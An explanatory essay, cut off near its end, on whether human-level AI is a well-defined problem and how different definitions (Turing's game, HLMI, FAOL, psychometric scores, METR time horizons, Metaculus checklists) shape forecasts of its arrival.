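# Whether the AI problem is well defined, and what that implies for forecasts of human-level AI

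## What it means for the AI problem to be well defined

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Computer scientists have been guessing when it will arrive ever since the first electronic computers, and sceptics object that this can't be predicted because nobody has clearly described what human-level AI is. Their objection is about the AI problem, which is how to build a system with general intelligence rather than one for a single task, such as playing chess or reading handwriting.

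The objection has some force. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse names an event that everyone will recognise when it comes, and works from a known process that leads to it. It isn't obvious that a forecaster of human-level AI has either. But "well defined" can mean several things, and a problem may be well defined in one sense and badly defined in another. The oldest famous forecast in the field illustrates this.

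### Turing's game and Turing's date

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" but replaces it with a question about a game. Turing argued that settling the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

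That is the whole criterion, with no pass mark or time limit. It also changes later in the same paper, when Turing has a man take the woman's seat. The game then becomes a contest between a man and a machine, and modern trials mostly follow that version.

The numbers people remember come from a separate prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, which means the machine would fool at least 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well language models imitate particular people, points out that this figure is part of the forecast, not the test.

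Turing based his figure of fifty years on estimates of storage and programming time. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that higher thinking used only a small part of that storage, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ digits. Machines of the day could feasibly store 10⁷ and were already fast enough. The remaining task was programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or roughly 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". To do it faster, he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

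### The machines that passed

No machine met the forecast by 2000. The relevant results came with large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue it. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each participant talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and judged real humans to be human more often than either.

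This was a two-party test, but Turing's game has three players. In a preregistered study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for five minutes, then picked which one was human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time (not statistically different from chance), and ELIZA 23% of the time.

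Both strong results depended on a prompt that told the model to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Those scores fail Turing's criterion but satisfy his forecast, since an interrogator who is wrong 36% of the time is right only 64% of the time. So his prediction came true about a quarter of a century late, even without the prompt.

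The result has held up since. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a replication in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five. They chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish language and culture would be difficult for a model, but in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided three.

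None of this settled whether the models were human-level. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and they took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human being. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." Turing worried about the opposite error, that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail the test unfairly. He answered that a machine that played well would put this worry to rest. He gave less attention to the possibility that a machine would play well and people would be unimpressed.

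*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that the conclusion holds "by reasonable standards", but those standards are in dispute. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that nobody can infer general intelligence from a passed test, because a system can pass by a method that works only for that test. Both sides can accept the scores and still disagree, because the dispute is over Turing's substitution of a game for the question of whether machines can think. Turing himself wrote that opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate.

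### Simon's well-structured problems

A more general account of what a clear problem looks like comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected the marks by which people recognise a well-structured problem. Three of them do most of the work:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
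2. There is a space of states that includes the starting point, the goal and everything the solver might pass through or consider on the way.
3. There is a set of permitted moves from one state to another.

Simon also requires that the same framework be able to express whatever the solver learns, that it match the laws of nature if the problem involves acting on the world, and that all this take only a practical amount of computation.

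Chess is the usual example of a clearly well-defined problem. The rules define checkmate and the legal moves, and the states are positions of pieces on a board. Simon was less sure, because a best move exists in principle but no player can compute it. A chess program instead maximises a rough score of the position, and it has a new problem whenever the opponent does something unexpected. Simon called chess well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He thought definite structure was "largely an illusion" that arises when people confuse the problem facing a solver of unlimited power with the one facing a real solver.

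By the same standards, building a mind is a much less well-defined problem than chess. People disagree about the criterion for success, as the aftermath of the Turing test shows. The states might be all possible computer programs, or all possible combinations of program, training data and hardware, and it's hard to say what such a list leaves out. Turing at first wanted to allow every engineering technique as a move, including methods so experimental that the builders could not describe how their machine worked. He then restricted the game to digital computers, partly because "every technique" would have included growing a person from a single cell. Roitblat argues in Simon's own terms that general intelligence is an ill-structured problem, because no one has specified the moves and no one can measure how close a given move brings us to a solution.

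People can still plan for an ill-structured problem. Simon's main example of one is designing a house. An architect starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of materials or plans, and produces a design by breaking the job into parts, such as the heating and the roof, that are each fairly well structured. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments settled the details between them. People finish houses and battleships, and they predict the completion dates with moderate success.

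### Three ways for a problem to be clear

Simon's criteria combine three things that a forecaster needs to distinguish. A *success test* is an agreed way to tell whether a system has solved the problem. A *solution in principle* is a procedure that would solve it given unlimited computing power. A *feasible method* is one that would solve it with resources people can obtain. The AI problem is conceptually clear to the extent that someone has stated each of these.

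*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, calls a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. It adds that one way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky concluded that all such problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind search through every possibility must eventually find a solution if one exists.

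A success test provides a solution in principle only if the test is mechanical, and Turing's isn't. Suppose someone searched for a winning program by testing every string of 10⁹ binary digits. There are 2 to the power of 10⁹ of them, a number about 300 million digits long. Unlimited computing power would generate the strings at once, but a human interrogator would still have to interview each one for five minutes. The searcher could replace the interrogator with a simulation, but a program that judges conversation as a person does is a good part of what the search was meant to find. Many medical problems also have a success test but no solution in principle. A clinical trial shows whether a drug cures a disease, but no amount of computing power will produce the drug unless someone knows enough about the body to simulate the trial.

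Chess has a solution in principle, since a computer could work through every line of play to the end and never make a mistake. But Minsky put the number of move choices at about 10¹²⁰, and reckoned that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long. The programs that beat grandmasters use methods that need less computation but play imperfectly. For intelligence itself, the best-known candidate for a solution in principle is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal agent, which also assumes unlimited computing power.

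There can be a feasible way to produce general intelligence without a definition of it or a theory of how it works. Parents already do this, with resources they mostly have, which is why Turing had to exclude "men born in the usual manner" from the machines allowed in his game. This doesn't show that engineers can do the same, but it does show that the argument "we don't understand intelligence, so we can't be close to building it" is missing a premise.

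### What a timeline states

In this field, a *timeline* is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Turing gave his forecast for the imitation game as a single figure, about fifty years, which leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, such as whether thirty years or seventy-five would have astonished him.

A forecaster can express uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive as a probability distribution, dividing 100% among the possible years of arrival and "never". If T is the year of arrival, the forecast is a curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that human-level AI has arrived by year t. The curve never falls as t increases. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2120. The median is 2045, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and the gap between 2030 and 2120 is a fair measure of the forecaster's uncertainty.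 Someone who knows very little can still make an honest forecast by spreading the probability over a very wide range of years. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made a forecast of this kind when he said that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred.

A forecaster cannot draw the curve without defining T, and a success test does this by specifying the event whose date is being forecast. The other two senses of clarity affect the shape of the curve. A forecaster who knows an affordable route and its cost can put most of the probability within a few years, but otherwise has to spread it over a longer period.

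### The two arguments

The case for giving a date goes roughly like this:

1. There is a target clear enough that people would recognise a system that hit it.
2. A known method gets closer to the target as its users put in more resources, such as computing power, data and labour.
3. Forecasters can estimate, at least within a range, how much the method needs.
4. Those resources grow at a rate that forecasters can predict.
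5. So forecasters can estimate a date, with error bars that come from the uncertainty in 3 and 4.

Turing's estimate has this form, with the game as the target, programming by hand as the method, 10⁹ digits as the requirement and sixty programmers as the supply. Premise 2 was wrong, since nobody wrote a winning program by hand. The winners learned from text, which is closer to Turing's educated child. Premise 3 was also far off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual sixteen binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some six thousand times Turing's figure, though a smaller model might have been enough. Even so, the date was off by only half the forecast period, which may be partly luck.

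The sceptic starts from the other end:

1. No one has said clearly what would count as human-level AI.
2. No one knows a method that would produce it, because the method depends on discoveries still to be made.
3. No one can predict when such discoveries will come.
4. A date requires a clear target and a known method.
5. So no one can give a date.

Roitblat similarly writes that general intelligence may be achievable but will take inventions and discoveries that are very hard to predict. Simon, who had much the same picture of ill-structured problems, came to the opposite view in 1973. He saw no reason to think that machines would need undiscovered concepts to handle such problems. Later developments count against his view on one point. The programs he had in mind worked by explicit rules and search, while today's language models are neural networks trained by backpropagation, a way of adjusting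 a network's internal numbers in proportion to their share of its errors. Roitblat cites backpropagation as an insight that the field had to wait for. But the field now has that insight, so the need for it no longer makes forecasting harder.

The fourth premise is probably the weakest step in the sceptic's argument. It is plausible if "a date" means a narrow range, but false if it means any probability distribution, since someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 can still choose one reading of the target and spread the probability widely. House-building looks like a counterexample even to the narrow reading, because builders routinely estimate completion dates for ill-structured projects. The sceptic can reasonably reply that builders have thousands of earlier houses to go by, while AI forecasters have no earlier artificial mind.

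## Definitions of human-level AI and the dates they produce

Forecasters can choose from many definitions of "human-level AI." Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Forecasts use far fewer, and most of those are based on either the work a system can do or the abilities it has.

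### Definitions based on work

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" in many fields at least as well as people can. OpenAI's founding charter has a similar definition. This kind of definition suits people who care about jobs and growth, but its meaning depends on which economy they have in mind. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work. By the standards of 1800, farm machinery would count as progress towards AGI. A forecaster can avoid this problem by specifying the year whose work counts.

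AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses a stricter test called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. The definition is very demanding because machines must be both better and cheaper at every task. A machine that could do everything except repair old violins would not qualify, and neither would one that matched Einstein at physics and the best living person at everything else but cost slightly more than hiring them.

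The same surveys have a second milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation meets that condition when unaided machines can "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", with the same exemption for jobs where being human is an advantage in itself. The exemption is unclear for jobs where being human is only part of the service, such as priest, nanny or professional footballer. Each respondent has to decide whether these jobs are exempt, and someone who exempts none of them might reasonably answer that FAOL will never arrive.

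### Definitions based on ability

Psychologists have measured general intelligence in people for over a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AGI debate has largely ignored their definition. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on which test scores rise and fall together. They test a system on each ability and award up to ten points for it, with a total of 100 meaning AGI.

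GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. It got eight points out of ten for general knowledge and none for reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, seeing or hearing. GPT-5, from 2025, scored about 57.

Adding up points lets strengths make up for gaps, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much this can affect a score. GPT-4 scored 100 on four parts of general knowledge and 0 on the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is 6.3 if the zero is replaced with 0.0001, since (100⁴ × 0.0001)^(1/5) ≈ 6.3. Without that replacement it is 0, because any product with a zero in it is zero.

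Some of the people this definition is modelled on would also fail to meet it. An AI with exactly Helen Keller's abilities would lose all the points for sight and hearing, so it could score at most 80 and would not count as AGI.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance at all, because a system can acquire almost any skill with enough practice and data. In Aguilera Briones's summary, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on new tasks. His test for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy.

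According to Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), an AI reached 85% on the first version in December 2024, about a year and a half before the median prediction of the four forecasters. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in a harder version, though that result is too old to be much of a guide to current models. A bright six-year-old is a hard case for any definition of this kind, because the child learns fast but can't do anyone's job. The opposite case is a system that can already do every job but never learns anything after its training. It would count as HLMI even though it isn't very intelligent by Chollet's standard.

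Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance separately from its breadth in their 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, rather than setting a single cut-off. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one is at least as good as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the scale runs up to "superhuman". They rated the language models of the time "emerging", as Aguilera Briones reports, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the verdict as competent *narrow* AI and no level of AGI. Even careful readers of the framework can therefore disagree about how it rates a system.

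A scale like this gives no date until the forecaster chooses a level, and a system's level can itself be unclear. A system that beat 99% of skilled adults on three-quarters of tasks, but only 20% of them on the rest, would be competent if three-quarters counts as "a wide range" and emerging if it doesn't.

### Task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI can complete. Like prediction loss, which tracks how badly a language model guesses the next piece of text, this *time horizon* is a number that can move with each new model. METR calculates it in four steps:

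1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. Some take seconds and others take many hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the value at which it crosses 80%.

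The curve has the form p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is task length, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, each doubling in length halves the odds of success. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, because 80% success means odds of four to one, and two doublings in length reduce those to even odds. A time horizon quoted without its percentage is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about four.

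In May 2026, seven months ago, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports this figure and a record of 1.5 hours less than three weeks earlier. The median forecast among the experts it surveyed was 3.4 hours for the end of the year, so most of the expected progress had happened before the survey closed.

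A time horizon is easier to extrapolate than a yes-or-no milestone, but nobody has established what length would count as human-level. A working day, a month and a career are all defensible choices. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes a person hours, while computers have done it instantly for decades, so the measured horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. A system could also have a one-month horizon in programming and be unable to run a meeting or change a tyre.

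### One survey, two wordings

HLMI and FAOL seem to describe the same event. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested whether AI researchers would treat them that way. Their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the best evidence available on how much wording matters. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered a $50 reward, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

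The survey randomly assigned 1,714 people to questions about HLMI and 774 to questions about FAOL, so a difference between the two groups' answers is unlikely to come from a difference between the people. Within each group, half of the respondents named the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves.

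| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart. Changing only the form of the question also had a large effect. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when people named years and 34 years away when they named probabilities. Sarma and colleagues describe framing effects of 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year difference in the survey.

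The gap between the milestones also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so it isn't an artefact of the curve-fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The dates for FAOL have been more than sixty years later than those for HLMI in all three rounds of the survey. In the 2016 round, which had 352 participants, those asked about FAOL put an even chance of it 122 years away (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

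This is odd, because logic points the other way. A job is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one big task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job better and more cheaply. So HLMI implies FAOL, and for any year t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

Full automation of labor (FAOL) could arrive before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job, but it shouldn't arrive later. Yet the respondents, as a group, placed FAOL seven decades after HLMI.

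### Where the 69 years might come from

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the survey's results, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, while HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047. If the milestones were the same event and any major disruption would prevent it, respondents would have to give at least a 60% chance to such a disruption before 2047 to bring the 50% down to 20%. That seems far too high for a typical AI researcher.

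The other difference is that before answering about FAOL, people estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will tend to give the date for that job. The word "every" in the HLMI question covers the same job, but nothing prompts the respondent to picture it. This seems the most likely explanation, though confirming it would take another experiment, such as one that asks people to name the hardest *task* before they answer about HLMI.

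People may also have read something into FAOL that isn't there. The commentator Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, considers whether respondents expected humans to bar AI from at least one job somewhere. The question told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but it is an easy instruction to forget. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, with people directing and checking it.)

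Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL in the years 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near one, which fits a difference in readings. The HLMI answers don't split this sharply. The 2116 date is therefore roughly an average between a group that expects FAOL this century and a group that hardly expects it at all, rather than a date that a typical respondent believes in.

Whatever the cause, the result suggests that a clear definition is not enough to produce a good forecast. Both milestones are about as exact as a sentence or two can make them. If the respondents had firm views about the future of automation, they could have applied those views to either wording and given similar dates. Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers, takes the median respondent, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling at least prevents people from choosing whichever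 answer they like. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the later FAOL date, so most people who have heard of the survey have heard only the HLMI date.

The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results still to come, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 figures as the latest from a large expert survey.

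### Newer milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its survey of April and May 2026 gives a more detailed definition of AGI than most. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system is compared with how well people did the work in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

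To settle who decides whether such a system exists, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that it does. The median expert said 80%. If the panel does agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% of cases in which the panel doesn't agree this century. Including them gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but newspaper readers who see "experts say 2050" are probably getting a date several years earlier than the experts expect.

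The experts' median date for the institute's milestone is three years later than the earlier survey's 2047 for HLMI, although the milestone looks easier in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and lets it cost five times as much as a person. The experts had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The milestone is harder in one way, since it specifies a 90th-percentile professional, but the larger reason for the later date may be that different people answered. Comparing dates from different surveys can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the panel, which is why the randomised comparison of HLMI and FAOL is useful.

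Forecasts can use the same label for different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a date for "HLMI", but defines it as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task", which leaves out both physical work and the requirement to be cheaper. The median forecast was 2030, from a group that the project describes as having fairly aggressive timelines.

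Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead defines AGI by a checklist. Its weaker question requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes a two-hour Turing test. According to Manifold's question of the same title, which copies the criteria, the judges can send images and audio and are instructed to make the test difficult. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews.

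In October 2025 the site's forecasters expected the weaker milestone in August 2027 and the stronger one in October 2033. By March 2026 the estimate for the stronger one was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. Defining a milestone by a checklist makes disputes about the outcome less likely, but it also makes the milestone somewhat less relevant. For example, an AI that could run a hospital might miss the weaker milestone because nobody had tested it on Montezuma's Revenge.

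### One future, four dates

Forecasts from different groups differ both because the groups define human-level AI differently and because they expect different things to happen. Imagining a forecaster who knows exactly what will happen helps separate the two. In the invented future below, desk work and physical work each account for half of all pay. The work columns show the share that AI can do as well as a strong professional, and the last column shows that share for the desk job where AI does worst.

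| Year | Ability score out of 100 | Desk work | Physical work | All work, by pay | Worst desk job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 100 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 2031 | 100 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 2035 | 100 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
| 2048 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose also that each figure first passes its threshold in the year shown, that AI costs about twice as much as a person in 2035, and that it becomes cheaper than a person at the last remaining tasks in 2048.

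By the psychometric definition, AGI arrives in 2029, when a system first scores 100. By the economic definition it arrives in 2031, when AI can do more than half of all work by value. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone has to wait until 2035 for the worst desk job to reach 90%. HLMI arrives in 2048. (FAOL would arrive in 2048 too, or earlier if the last task to fall was one that nobody does for a living.)

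The four dates cover nineteen years even though the forecaster isn't uncertain about anything. The size of that spread depends on how fast AI improves between the first threshold and the last. If the systems of 2029 were good enough to speed up AI research and robotics dramatically, everything in the table might happen by 2032, and the choice of definition would hardly matter. If physical work turned out to be very hard to automate, that choice could change the date by fifty years. So two people who disagree about how much definitions matter may be disagreeing about how quickly AI will reach the later thresholds.

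### Whether "human-level" means anything

Some critics think the idea of a human level is the problem, because no such level exists. People's abilities differ widely, and AI systems are much better at some things than others. By the time a system's weakest ability matches a person's, its strongest will be far beyond anyone's, so there may never be a time when the system is at human level.

This is a fair description, but it shows that the term is ambiguous rather than incoherent. An uneven system still has a date when its first ability overtakes people's and a date when its last one does. HLMI is an attempt to name the second. Aguilera Briones makes a better version of the complaint, arguing that definitions based on levels, psychometrics and the speed of learning describe "three quantities" rather than giving three estimates of one. On this view, AGI resembles what the philosopher W. B.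 Gallie called an essentially contested concept, like art or democracy, where the word is used to praise as well as describe and more evidence won't end the argument. That may well be true of the word, but people can still forecast one of the quantities as long as they say which.

In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues argue instead that AGI is already here. Aguilera Briones tested a simplified claim of this kind, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported it. The definitions based on levels, psychometrics and learning speed did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts might differ for the systems of late 2026.

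People who think AGI has arrived are right that no human could meet the more demanding definitions, since nobody is better than a typical worker at every task. Milestones like HLMI and FAOL compare a machine with the whole human workforce, whereas the claim that AGI is already here compares it with one person. Someone can hold without contradiction that AI met the one-person standard in 2026 and won't meet the workforce standard until 2047.

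The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the vagueness matters less than it seems. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can see the cloud and pack ropes for when they can't see far ahead, even though the air gets hazier gradually and no particular step takes them into the cloud. Ord sets the bar for AGI a little higher than the *Nature* comment does, but agrees that people can already debate whether AGI is here.

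The comparison works well for planning far in advance. It works less well for a law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives, because those must specify an exact point. Ord's solution is to choose a threshold according to what the plan depends on. Ord uses AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date for this is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. That interval is far wider than the nineteen-year spread in the invented example, so the definition accounts for a fairly small part of Ord's uncertainty.

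Sarma and colleagues similarly find that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement between experts, but that a lot remains when people use the same definition and have the same information. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions. The raw answers to the HLMI question support this. Everyone in that group read the same sentence, but the middle 70% of their estimates of the years until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50.

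Ord gives another example from 2023, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the ranges of years they considered possible overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

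## Formal theories of intelligence and the test of an unlimited computer

A success test lets people recognise human-level AI when it arrives, but doesn't tell them how to build it. One way to check whether researchers understand how to build it is to imagine a programmer who has a computer with unlimited speed and memory. If the programmer still can't write a program that solves the problem, more computing power wouldn't help, and the programmer doesn't yet understand what the program would have to do.

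*Unbounded analysis*, an article on method in AI safety research, points out that someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Passing this test requires an actual program. The article imagines a philosopher of chess who says that the ideal player always chooses the move with the greatest goodness, and who gives goodness a symbol so that the theory looks like mathematics. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and accepts moves, but would get stuck on calculating how good a move is.

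### Chess from Poe to Shannon

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited an automaton that seemed to play chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (*Southern Literary Messenger*, 1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside it, but he also thought he could prove this without looking. He argued that a machine like Charles Babbage's can calculate with gears because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent can do something unexpected at any time. He added that the automaton sometimes lost. He thought a true machine would always win, because a machine that wins every game is no harder to make, in principle, than one that wins a single game.

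The mathematician Claude Shannon called this last argument a non sequitur. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because it is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the results, assuming that it will choose the best continuation for itself and that its opponent will choose the worst for it. Although the position doesn't determine the next move, as Poe said, it does determine the list of legal moves, which gears can work through.

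Shannon had already derived the figure of 10¹²⁰ that Minsky later gave for chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives (10³)⁴⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine examining a million of these a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic gives about 10¹⁰⁶. A machine could also play perfectly by looking up each move in a dictionary of all possible positions, of which Shannon counted roughly 10⁴³. Both methods are impractical, but one involves 10⁷⁷ times as many items as the other, so knowing that a problem can be solved in principle tells us very little about how much time or memory a solution requires.

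For practical play, Shannon suggested looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, with a queen worth nine points, a rook five and a pawn one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's proposal. This required both faster hardware and new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue explaining the theory, uses this history to argue that the test matters, since Shannon was about fifty years from a champion program while a person as confused as Poe was about 150 years away.

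People can learn what a problem involves by building a simple machine, as well as by imagining an unlimited computer. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king, whatever the opponent did. It followed a short set of rules and needed hardly any computation. Anyone who watched it would have seen that a machine can respond to an opponent's free choices, which would have cleared up Poe's confusion.

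### Predicting with every possible program

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) considers the AI problem solved when a system can handle a wide range of problems that people usually think require human-level intelligence. His solution, which assumes an unlimited computer, builds on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction.

Take the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then it gives 58. The data can't decide between the two rules. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff made it exact:

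1. Choose a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program.
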